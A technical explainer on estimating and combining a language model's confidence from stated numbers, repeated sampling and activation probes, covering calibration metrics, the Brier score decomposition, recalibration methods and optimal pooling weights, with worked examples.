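# Combining a language model's stated, sampled and internal confidence into one estimate

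## Three ways to read a model's confidence, and how to score them

A language model's confidence in an answer is a score for how likely that answer is to be correct. Models write fluently even when they are wrong, so the tone of an answer is a poor guide to its truth. Three better guides are in wide use. Researchers can ask the model to state its confidence as a number, ask it the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which answers are correct. Each of these is a confidence channel, and the channels often give different scores for the same answer. Much of forecasters' long-standing theory for combining several probabilities of one event into a single better one also applies to language models.

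Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, give an example in which two of the channels differ. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which UK city was the first to be a European City of Culture, in 1990. The right answer is Glasgow. The model answered York, added that it was not entirely certain, and put its confidence at 85 out of 100. A classifier applied to the model's activations just before the answer gave York a score of 0.665. The paper reports no repeated samples for this question, so suppose that ten more runs had produced York six times, Glasgow three times and Edinburgh once. The third channel, agreement with York, would then be 0.6.

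The system can give the user the answer York, abstain, or send the answer to a person for checking. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025) names abstention and human review among the main reasons for wanting a confidence score. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest scheme, which replaces any answer scoring below a threshold with "I do not know".

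The threshold follows from the penalties for wrong answers and for checks. Suppose a wrong answer has a penalty of 5, and a check has a penalty of 1 and always finds the truth. Sending out an answer that is right with probability p has an average penalty of 5 × (1 − p), which is below 1 only when p is above 0.8. York would go straight to the user at the stated 85, but to the checker at 0.665 or 0.6. This reasoning goes back to a rejection rule that Chow published in 1970, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The rule takes one probability as input, and it gives good decisions only if answers with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

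### The channels and their formulas

For stated confidence, the model gives a number s from 1 to 100 along with its answer, and the score is s/100. Xi and colleagues told the model to think step by step about its confidence, then print the answer and the number on one line.

Sampled agreement needs K further answers to the same question, drawn with some randomness in the choice of words. For a chosen answer a, the score is

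agreement(a) = (number of the K samples that match a) / K

which is the form that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, with K around 20. "Match" has to mean agreement in meaning. Lin and colleagues point out that "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are one answer in three spellings. A small K also makes for a coarse score: *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares three samples with the answer the model gives when it always takes its most probable next word, so only 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 can occur.

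The probe score comes from logistic regression. While the model processes text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, the activation vector h. The probe multiplies each number by a fitted weight, adds the products and a constant, and squashes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

For Qwen3-14B, h has 5,120 entries. Xi and colleagues read it at layer 24 of 40, at the last position before the answer begins. They fitted w and b on about 10,000 of the model's own answers, each marked right or wrong, to questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. The total inside the sigmoid is the logarithm of the odds, so York's 0.665 corresponds to a total of about 0.69. Fitting to these marks gives the probe an advantage over the raw stated number and the raw agreement share, which are not fitted to any.

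Some studies add a fourth channel, token probability, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer as it wrote them. Multiplying these probabilities together penalises answers for their length, so many researchers average or normalise them. In a related method, P(True), researchers show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and record the probability the model assigns to the word "True". The question resembles a request for stated confidence, but the measurement comes from the output probabilities.

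Semantic entropy, a sampling method, groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share (or the total probability) of group j. It is zero when every sample agrees and increases as they disagree more. The invented York samples, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, give about 0.90. That figure stays the same whichever answer is being judged, whereas sampled agreement gives York 0.6 and Glasgow 0.3. A plain count of distinct meanings has the same limitation, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs through Minimum Bayes Risk* (2025) points out, because it describes the spread of the samples and cannot score individual outputs.

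### The event to forecast

All these scores are meant to predict whether this answer is correct. The label y is 1 if it is and 0 if it is not. This is easy to confuse with whether the model usually gets the question right. In the invented samples, 60% of runs say York, which is wrong, and 30% say Glasgow, which is right. For the answer York, then, y = 0, while agreement is 60% and the model's accuracy on the question is 30%. Only the agreement can be calculated without an answer key.

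The literature separates confidence about a question from confidence in a particular answer, but the terms vary. Xia and colleagues distinguish overall confidence from the confidence that goes with each response, while Zhang and colleagues use "uncertainty" for the question and "confidence" for the answer. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates the model's knowledge of each question by sampling and includes that estimate as a separate variable in its regressions. Without that variable, a signal about the answer could seem predictive only because it reflects which questions are easy.

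In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked models to state their confidence as a number both before answering (will you succeed?) and after (is this answer right?). The models included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models. The later number was more accurate in nearly every setting, most clearly on mathematics, where working through the problem gives the model evidence that isn't in the question.

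### Calibration and sorting

A channel is calibrated if, among answers with score p, a fraction p are correct, for every p that it produces. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by score, commonly ten of equal width. In each bin b, take the gap between the mean score and the share of correct answers, drop the sign, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of answers n_b that each bin holds:

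ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |mean score in b − share correct in b|

Chance makes average confidence and accuracy differ a little in each bin, and because ECE ignores the sign of these differences, they add up instead of cancelling. Xi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.015 for their probe on 10,000 answers, but between 0.028 and 0.053 on ten random subsets of 500. Lin and colleagues add that the number of bins and how they are drawn can change which method scores best. For both reasons, small differences in ECE between papers deserve little attention.

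AUROC is the chance that a random correct answer has a higher score than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. Only the order of the scores matters, so halving a set of well-calibrated scores would leave AUROC unchanged but make the scores badly calibrated.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) explains that a probe can reach a high AUROC on a pool of answers to many questions by recognising which questions are hard. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question avoids this problem. When Xi and colleagues sampled 1,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each, their probe reached an AUROC of 0.948 over all the answers. On the 266 questions where Qwen3-14B was sometimes right and sometimes wrong, the within-question AUROC was 0.743. Pooled over four question sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.650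 for the probe, 0.637 for the frequency of the answer among the samples and 0.596 for the stated number. All three channels are therefore far better at identifying which questions the model can answer than at identifying which of its answers to a question is right. This is a serious limitation for someone choosing between two answers to the same question, such as York and Glasgow, but a smaller one for someone who has one answer per question and must decide whether to trust it.

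### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the mean of (p − y)² over all answers; lower is better. Unlike ECE it needs no bins, and unlike AUROC it depends on the actual probabilities. If an answer is correct with probability q, the expected penalty for a score of p is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is smallest at p = q. Exaggeration in either direction can only hurt on average, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

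In 1973 Murphy showed how to take the Brier score apart. Put answers with the same score into one group. Group g has n_g answers, score p_g and a share o_g correct, and the share correct over all n answers is ō. Then

- reliability = Σ (n_g / n)(p_g − o_g)², the penalty for miscalibration;
- resolution = Σ (n_g / n)(o_g − ō)², the credit for separating answers with different rates of correctness;
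- outcome uncertainty = ō(1 − ō), which depends only on how often the model is right;

and Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome uncertainty.

For example, if six of ten answers are correct, outcome uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A channel gives five of the ten answers a confidence of 0.9, and four of those are correct. It gives the other five a confidence of 0.6, and two of those are correct. The first five contribute 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 to the sum of squared errors, and the second five contribute 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40. The total is 2.25, which divided by ten answers gives a Brier score of 0.225.

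The channel gave 0.9 confidence to answers that were right 80% of the time and 0.6 to answers that were right 40% of the time, so reliability is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.025. The two groups' accuracies are 0.2 above and 0.2 below the overall rate, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. With the uncertainty term of 0.24, the score is again 0.025 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.225. The table compares this channel with three alternatives on the same ten answers.

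| Scores for the ten answers | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five, 0.6 for five | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| The same groups at 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 for every answer | 0.09 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

In the third row, every answer gets the same confidence, which is the base rate (the overall share of correct answers). These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting answers. A threshold of 0.8 sends all ten answers to the checker, and a threshold of 0.5 sends none. Judged by ECE alone, this row would still beat the first. In the second row, recalibration, which fits a map from raw scores to probabilities on labelled answers, removes the reliability penalty without changing the ordering.

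Real channels come close to the bottom row. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, put 97.7% of its stated scores at the top of the scale on a test where it was right 57.2% of the time. Those scores had an AUROC of 0.554. Probes on the same model scored between 0.619 and 0.837, depending on where they read the activations, so the activations held a good deal of information for telling right answers from wrong ones that was missing from the stated scores.

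Xi and colleagues break down the Brier scores for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA. The stated number has a Brier score of 0.184, with reliability 0.052 and resolution 0.059. The probe has a score of 0.081, with reliability 0.001 and resolution 0.116. (The parts do not add up exactly because scores within a bin differ.) Roughly half of the probe's lead of about 0.10 is reliability, a gap that a good recalibration of the stated number could remove. The other half is resolution, which has to come from another source of information because no rescaling can supply it.

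The probe's lead over the stated number does not make it good everywhere, and a Brier score means little without the base rate's score for comparison. On SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, Qwen3-14B was right only 6.6% of the time. The probe's Brier score there was 0.076, against 0.532 for the stated number. A constant forecast of 6.6% would have beaten both, with a score equal to the outcome uncertainty of 0.061, though one would have to know that rate in advance. The probe still ordered the answers better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.70.

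The ranking of the channels also isn't fixed. On TriviaQA with a small Llama model, Hobelsberger and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.700 for a single stated number, 0.793 for the average similarity of repeated samples and 0.841 for token probability. With Qwen3-14B on the same kind of question, Xi and colleagues found that the stated number did better than token probability, at 0.825 against 0.636. A likely reason is that Qwen reasons at length before it answers, and by the time it writes "York", the reasoning has already made that word nearly certain.

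If the best channel changes with the model and the task, combining them is the obvious choice. Pooling human forecasts works well when each forecaster has seen something the others have not, but it gains little when they all share the same mistake. Here the stated number, the repeated samples and the activations all come from one set of weights, trained on one body of text. Only the probe adds outside information, through the right-or-wrong labels used to fit it. If training left a strong false link between York and the title, that link could raise all three scores at once. The gain from combining the scores therefore depends on how much separate information each one carries.

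## Collecting the scores and putting them on one scale

York has a stated score of 0.85, a probe score of 0.665 and an agreement score of 0.6, which is invented for this example. Averaging the raw scores would mean little, because the model may state 0.85 or more for nearly every answer and the agreement score comes from only ten samples. Before the scores are pooled, they must all refer to the same answer, and a score of 0.7 should mean the same rate of correctness in every channel.

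The first choice is which channels to collect, and it depends mostly on access.

| Access | Channel it adds | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|
| The text of one reply | Stated confidence | One short request |
| The text of many replies | Sampled agreement | K further answers, plus matching them |
| The probabilities of the output words | Token probability | Almost none |
| The activations | Probe score | Almost none, after labelling answers and training |

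Sampled confidence costs the most to collect, because the system has to draw K answers to every question, even the easy ones. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) calculate when sampling saves money in a system that passes doubtful questions from a small model to a large one. If a large-model answer costs γ times as much as a small-model answer, and the system passes on a share r of the questions, sampling is cheaper than always using the large model only when γ > K / (1 − r). With ten samples and 10% of questions passed on, a large-model answer must cost more than 11.1 times as much as a small-model answer.

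### One answer for every score

The next step is to choose one answer for all the scores to refer to. The model answers once, taking its most probable next word each time, and that exact string is saved. The model then states its confidence in that string, samples count only if they match it, the probe reads the activations at its words, and the grader marks it right or wrong. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) gives this as an alignment rule for stated confidence, token probability and the correctness label, and the rule extends naturally to the other channels.

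The rule is easy to break by accident. *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with majority voting, which returns the answer of the largest group of samples and uses that group's share as the score. This works well on its own, but the score may be for a different answer from the one being checked. If the fixed answer is Glasgow and seven of ten samples give York, the largest group's 0.7 is a score for York. The stated number and the probe score are for Glasgow, whose agreement is at most 0.3. The paper's own method has a related problem. It trains a model to state its confidence before it answers, which takes only about ten tokens, so the number predicts whether the model will answer the question correctly and can't refer to a specific answer.

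Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang measured the probability of each answer from five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced the answer. The mean score rose from 0.149 to 0.732 and AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the ranking of the answers changed as well as their scores. When a model judges its own answers, the right probability to use is the one measured after the prompt that produced them.

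Stated confidence depends partly on how an answer is written. When Kim and Kang replaced one accepted form of a correct TriviaQA answer with the standard form, stated confidence rose by 0.114 on average. A system that asks for confidence in a second request should therefore give the model its own answer back unedited. In Kim and Kang's tests, doing this changed confidence by at most 0.022, so a much larger change probably comes from a formatting error.

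### Asking for the number

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) gives a usable prompt for collecting stated confidence. After the model answers, a separate prompt asks for only an integer from 0 to 100 and defines 0 as almost no chance of being correct, 70 as moderate confidence and 100 as total certainty.

Plotting the stated scores before computing anything from them shows whether they cluster on a few values. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that the three most common values made up 78% to 92% of replies across six models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right on 85% of those questions. Scores stuck near 90 or 100 are the usual sign that stated confidence has failed, and recalibration cannot separate the correct answers scored 95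 from the wrong ones.

Changing the scale can help a little. Dai and Wang adjusted for accuracy and found that all seven models they compared separated right answers from wrong ones better on a scale of 0 to 20. GPT-5.2's score on that measure rose from 0.92 to 0.95. Raising the bottom of the scale to 60 made things worse, because the models still answered near the top.

Using a second format is a stronger check than using a second scale. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) ran this check in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. Their study was pre-registered, meaning they fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before seeing the results. They tested five of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, including a 7-billion model both before and after instruction training. The six tiers of questions were PopQA questions about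 well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure subjects, SimpleQA questions, school arithmetic from GSM8K, easier MATH problems and harder MATH problems. Each of the 30 combinations of model and tier, which they call cells, had 500 questions.

They asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 (format A), as one of five labels from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA (format B), and as a choice to answer or pass, scored +1 for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass (format C). If all three formats measured the same underlying confidence, they should rank the questions in a similar order. The researchers required a rank correlation of at least 0.60, but found 0.126 between the number and the labels, −0.069 between the number and the choice, and 0.247 between the labels and the choice.

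The correlations are low partly because 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher, and when most values are nearly tied, there is little variation for a rank correlation to measure. The models' choices show the inconsistency more directly. Under format C, answering has a positive expected score when p − 2(1 − p) > 0, or p > 2/3, so a model that is really 90% sure should never pass. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a number of 90 or more.

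Larger models' scores may change less when the request is reworded. *Look It Up* (2025) compared two wordings of a confidence request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. Both wordings asked for a number between 0 and 1, though, which is a much smaller change than asking for a bet instead of a number. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) tried seven variants of the request, changing the scale, the key word or the use of verbal labels. Its stability index for stated confidence was 0.986 when the request stayed fixed and 0.913 when the request varied.

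A sensible routine is to ask the model for both a number from 0 to 20 and a label or a bet, and to keep the two as separate raw scores. If they rank the questions very differently, answers already marked right or wrong can show which score has the better resolution. Averaging the scores first would hide the disagreement.

### Drawing samples and matching them

Measuring agreement between sampled answers requires choosing a temperature, the setting that controls how randomly the model picks words. At a temperature close to zero, every sample repeats the first answer, so agreement is always near 1. Hobelsberger and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on four question sets, using a small Llama model and sampling answers together with stated scores. They found no best value overall, though most of the gains came between 0.6 and 0.8.

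To group the answers by meaning, Pishehvar and colleagues first cut each reply down to its short final answer. A second, much smaller model then estimates whether one answer implies another, and two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other with a probability above 0.5. Both directions are needed because a one-way test would count "Glasgow" and "a city in Scotland" as the same answer, even though only the first implies the second. Poor matching leads to low agreement on questions with long answers, and reading a few dozen groups will usually reveal the problem.

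The formula in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) counts the fixed answer as an extra matching sample, so York, with six matches in ten samples, gets 7/11 = 0.64 instead of 0.6. Either version works after recalibration if it is used consistently.

Ten samples give a noisy reading. Suppose that the model would give the fixed answer in a share a of an unlimited number of runs. With K independent samples, the standard error of the measured share is

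standard error = √(a(1 − a) / K)

For a true agreement of a = 0.8, the standard deviation of the sampled agreement is 0.126 at K = 10 and 0.063 at K = 40, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. The chance that such an answer scores 0.6 or less is about 12% at K = 10 and about 0.3% at K = 40. The noise also raises the expected Brier score of the raw agreement by its variance, a(1 − a)/K, which is 0.016 at K = 10 and 0.004 at K = 40. Differences in Brier score between channels are often no larger than that.

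The benefit of drawing more samples shrinks quickly. On psychology questions in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), the average AUROC of agreement rose from 0.633 with two samples to 0.700 with five and 0.725 with eight.

Drawing more samples doesn't correct a wrong belief. If the model wrongly answers York in 60% of runs, more samples only give a more precise estimate of that 60%. Hobelsberger and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model repeats the same wrong answer every time and gets a high consistency score. If doubling the number of samples, K, barely changes the Brier score on labelled answers, sampling noise is no longer the main problem.

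### Training the probe

*LUMOS* (2026) runs the question and an answer through the model and takes the activations of every layer at the last token (a token is a word or piece of a word). It rescales each entry to a common mean and spread, fits a separate logistic regression for each layer, and keeps the layer with the highest AUROC on a development set. *LUMOS* trains on one right and one wrong answer per question because it aims to measure what a model has retained. A confidence channel should train on the model's own answers, with right and wrong ones in their natural proportions, since those are the answers it will score.

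The middle layers are the place to start when fitting a probe. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim, 2026) fitted a classifier to each layer of Qwen2.5-7B, using questions that came with a passage containing the answer. AUROC was 0.765 at the input, 0.882 at block 17 and 0.833 at block 27, the last. The best Gemma 3 4B probe in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also used a middle layer, and a probe on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.805.

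*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found the strongest signal at the tokens that carry the answer, such as "York", rather than at the full stop or the polite sentence after it. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) builds on the same choice. The signal is also strong at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe at that point predicted whether the model's first attempt at a programming task would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for prompt length alone. However, a probe there must give York and Glasgow the same score, because the model hasn't written either one yet.

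The comparison with prompt length belongs in every probe experiment. A probe that does no better than a baseline with access only to the question has probably learned which questions are hard, and the baseline takes less compute. Pishehvar and colleagues found the same problem with semantic entropy, a sampling signal. It seemed to predict a small model's mistakes on invented arithmetic problems very well, but multiplying the number of digits by the number of operations did equally well without any model. On GSM8K, semantic entropy beat its difficulty baseline by a wide margin, with an AUROC of 0.871. Without the baselines, both results would have looked like successes. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved the prediction of correctness by 2.4 percentage points over the best question-based baseline, which is within the noise, and did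 worse than the baseline on one subset.

As a baseline, Ghosh and colleagues used TF-IDF, which depends only on the words in the question and gives rare ones more weight. To train their probes, they drew ten answers to each question, computed the semantic entropy, and labelled the question "inconsistent" if its entropy was above the median for its cell. Unusually, the probes were therefore trained to predict how much the answers would vary, without any information about whether they were correct. Ghosh and colleagues applied the probes at the last prompt token and recorded the first layer at which AUROC reached 0.65.

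That layer came about 7% of the way through the network for factual questions and 28% for reasoning. The pre-registered test, with five depths, supported the difference only marginally. A later run with 21 depths supported it more clearly, though GSM8K accounts for much of the gap. At that layer, the probe failed to beat the word counts in 9 of the 11 factual cells, and in 12 of all 24 cells that passed the validity checks. With the 7-billion-parameter instruction-trained model on obscure PopQA questions, for example, the probe reached 0.697 and the word counts 0.788. The early layer for factual questions therefore doesn't establish that models encode very early whether they can recall a fact.

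Deeper layers look better. The best layer beat the word counts in all 11 factual cells, scoring 0.863 in the example just given. Some of that lead is luck, because picking the best of 21 layers on the same small set of questions favours the probe.

Probes also commonly look too good because of leakage between training and test data. If each question has ten answers and the answers are split 75–25 at random, the probability that a question has answers in both the training and test sets is 1 − 0.75¹⁰ − 0.25¹⁰, or about 94%. The probe can then score test answers by matching them to questions from training. Sharma and colleagues compared this split with one that kept all of a question's answers together, and the leaky split raised AUROC by between less than one point and more than 13 points, on a 100-point scale. The remedy is to split by question and to fit every preparatory step, including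 the rescaling, on the training questions alone. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* also groups its cross-validation by question when it sets the strength of the probe's penalties.

A leak can also lower the score. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used pairs of near-identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 0.244, far below chance. Keeping each pair together raised it to 0.56. In another test, a probe performed at chance because a start-of-text marker had been duplicated by mistake.

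Two quick controls catch many such faults. One retrains the probe on shuffled labels, and the other applies the probe to the raw embedding of the last prompt token, before any layer has processed the question. Both should give an AUROC of about 0.5. Ghosh and colleagues ran both and dropped a cell where the second control gave 0.634. They also found that an early version of their code had kept recording activations while the model wrote its answer, so the supposedly pre-answer activations contained the answer.

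A probe that passes all of these checks can still fail on new subjects. Li and colleagues trained probes on mathematics and found that the improvement in calibration did not consistently carry over to code and factual questions.

### Recalibrating each channel

Each channel now has raw scores and a set of labelled answers, and each needs its own recalibration map.

Platt scaling, which the computer scientist John Platt published in 1999, uses a curve with two adjustable numbers:

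p = sigmoid(a × log-odds(s) + b), where log-odds(s) = ln(s / (1 − s))

The slope a stretches or compresses the scores, and b shifts them all up or down. Suppose fitting to the labels gives a = 0.8 and b = −1 for stated confidence. York's 0.85 has log-odds of 1.73. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 1 leaves 0.39, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.60. In the same way, a stated 0.95 becomes 0.80. Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so they need a small correction first. For agreement, we can use (matches + 0.5) / (K + 1), which turns ten matches out of ten into 0.95.

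The shift b lets Platt scaling move a score from above one half to below it. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, divides the log-odds by a single positive number, so a score above one half stays above one half however bad the model is. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two methods on Gemma3-1B, a very small Google model. On a set of science questions, the ECE of the model's stated scores was 0.687 before correction, 0.262 after temperature scaling and 0.030 after Platt scaling.

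Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score should never mean a lower probability. Sort the answers by score, compute the share correct at each level, and wherever a level has a lower share than the one below it, merge the two. Take ten answers at each of five stated levels:

| Stated score | Correct out of ten | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | 6 | 0.55 |
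| 0.85 | 5 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is lower at 0.85 than at 0.80, so isotonic regression merges the two levels into one, with 11 correct answers out of 20. The method can fit any rising curve, but each merger removes the difference in score between the merged levels. Across 22 pairs of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral*, isotonic regression reduced about 20 levels of stated confidence to about 5 on average, and to a single level in the worst cases, while Platt scaling kept all of them.

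Isotonic regression has a more serious problem at the ends of the scale, where it can output probabilities of exactly 0 or 1. If all ten answers at 0.95 had been correct, it would have assigned them a probability of 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested this on the outputs of a standard tree-based classifier for 15 datasets. By its criterion, the confidence scores were risky on 6 datasets before recalibration, on 11 after isotonic regression and on 3 after Platt scaling. The problem is worse when pooling log-odds, because a probability of 1 has infinite log-odds, so a single channel at 1 overrides all the others. Limiting the output to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 prevents this.

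If ECE is the only measure, isotonic regression often does best, as it did in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026), a study of mathematics questions in which 50 labelled answers were already enough for a substantial improvement. But in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026), which compared the maps on stated, token-probability and sampling scores, Platt scaling had the lowest error in five of six comparisons and isotonic regression was unstable on small sets. A possible reason, noted in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), is that isotonic regression has no built-in minimum for the number of answers behind each step. Platt scaling is therefore the safer default, and isotonic regression makes sense when there are many hundreds of labelled answers and the plot clearly doesn't fit a sigmoid.

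The labelled answers for this step must come from questions that the probe did not train on. A probe with thousands of weights overfits its training answers and gives them scores close to 0 or 1 that are nearly all correct. A map fitted to those scores would barely change them, so the probe would still be overconfident on new questions. Ghosh and colleagues divided each cell into 60% for training, 20% for calibration and 20% for testing. The labels also need checking. When people reviewed 200 of that study's automatic grades, they agreed with 195, and the other five were for correct mathematics answers that the grader had marked wrong because of formatting.

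Kim and Kang found that a map fitted to token probabilities under one prompt did not carry over to another, so a map needs refitting when the prompt, model, temperature or K changes. The fitted slope can also reveal problems. A Platt slope near zero means that the channel hardly separates correct answers from incorrect ones, and its map will return something close to the base rate for every answer. A negative slope means that higher scores go with more errors, often because of a sign mistake in the code. Even when each channel is well calibrated, the pooled score may not be, and it may need its own map.

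### Comparing the recalibrated scores

Ghosh and colleagues followed this procedure, then compared the channels on the 842 test questions, from 10 cells, that had all three scores. They used the five labels for stated confidence. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Channel | ECE (10 bins) | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
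| Probe score | 0.034 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampled agreement | 0.068 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence is the best channel by ECE and sampled agreement the worst, but the order is reversed by Brier score. Assigning the base rate to every answer would give a Brier score of 0.202. Stated confidence improves on that by 0.031 and sampled agreement by 0.056. Stated confidence has a low ECE because its recalibrated values stay close to the base rate. In nine of the ten cells, they never went above 0.5.

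The gap between the probe and sampled agreement is weak evidence about probes in general. These probes were trained to predict scatter among the samples, so they approximated the sampling channel with less compute. Probes trained on correctness might have outperformed sampled agreement. The models were also small, all from one family and far weaker than current ones. The reversal should still transfer, because it follows from how ECE works.

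The same study shows how a cut-off can create a false pattern of disagreement. The researchers had planned to label each recalibrated score high if it was above 0.5 and low otherwise. Of 831 questions, this gave 90 with low stated confidence and high sampled agreement, and only 9 with high stated confidence and low sampled agreement. But in eight of the nine cells involved, recalibrated stated confidence never rose above 0.5, so no question there could fall into the second group. All 90 questions in the first group came from two cells. The 10-to-1 ratio is therefore not strong evidence that models understate what they know. When the researchers instead subtracted one score from the other, the differences averaged close to zero (mean −0.006, standard deviation 0.114). Disagreement between channels is better measured as a difference on the common scale than as a count of questions in high and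 low categories.

Agreement between the channels can also mislead. Over the whole test set, the raw stated and probe scores had a rank correlation of 0.086, which rose to 0.83 after recalibration within each cell. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the cells. Each recalibration map pulls its scores towards the accuracy of its cell, so both channels come out high on easy cells and low on hard ones, even if they are unrelated on individual questions.

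## How much pooling can gain when errors are correlated

After recalibration, each channel's probabilities are right on average, but they can still be too high for some answers and too low for others. A weighted average helps to the extent that these errors cancel, as when one channel's probability for an answer is too high and another's is too low. If both are too high by the same amount, the average is too high by that amount too.

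A channel's probability p is too high if it exceeds q, the best probability that anyone could work out from all the channels' scores together, given unlimited labelled answers to learn from. If 45% of answers with exactly York's set of scores are correct, then q for York is 0.45, and a channel that gives York 0.60 has an error of 0.15. This gap, e = p − q, is the channel's avoidable error, since someone who made perfect use of all the scores would avoid it. The error correlation r between two channels is the correlation between their avoidable errors over many answers.

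### The best weights for two channels

Give channel 1 a weight of w and channel 2 a weight of 1 − w, so that the weights sum to one. The error of the average is then w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂. If the two errors average zero and have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the variance of the pooled error is

variance = w²σ₁² + (1 − w)²σ₂² + 2w(1 − w) r σ₁σ₂

The correlation appears only in the last term. Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest variance:

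w* = (σ₂² − r σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2r σ₁σ₂)

Bates and Granger published this result in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They pooled two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, choosing the weights from each set's past errors, and found that the pooled forecasts could have a lower mean squared error than either set alone.

Take invented figures for two channels. The stated number has avoidable errors with a standard deviation of 0.20, the probe's have a standard deviation of 0.12, and the error correlation is 0.2. The product r σ₁σ₂, which is the covariance of the errors, is 0.2 × 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.0048. The best weight for the stated number is therefore

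(0.0144 − 0.0048) / (0.04 + 0.0144 − 0.0096) = 0.0096 / 0.0448 = 0.21

and the probe gets the other 0.79. The pooled error variance is 0.0123, compared with 0.0144 for the probe alone. The stated number has nearly three times the probe's error variance, and the pool is still better with it than without it.

### When a weaker channel is worth adding

Whether the weaker channel gets a positive weight depends on the top of the fraction, because the bottom is the variance of e₁ − e₂ and can't be negative. If channel 1 is the weaker one, σ₂² − r σ₁σ₂ is above zero only when

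r < σ₂ / σ₁

The error correlation must be below the ratio of the smaller standard deviation to the larger. For the stated number and the probe, that ratio is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.6, so a correlation of 0.2 is well below the limit. A channel with twice the probe's standard deviation would need a correlation below 0.5.

The weaker channel gets a weight of zero when r is exactly σ₂ / σ₁. Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023) point out in *Too similar to combine?* that this happens when one forecast equals the other plus unrelated noise. Sampling can produce such a pair. If a system draws 40 answers and computes agreement once from all 40 and once from the first ten, the ten-answer score is a noisier version of the 40-answer score. It should get no weight, even though the two scores look like separate channels.

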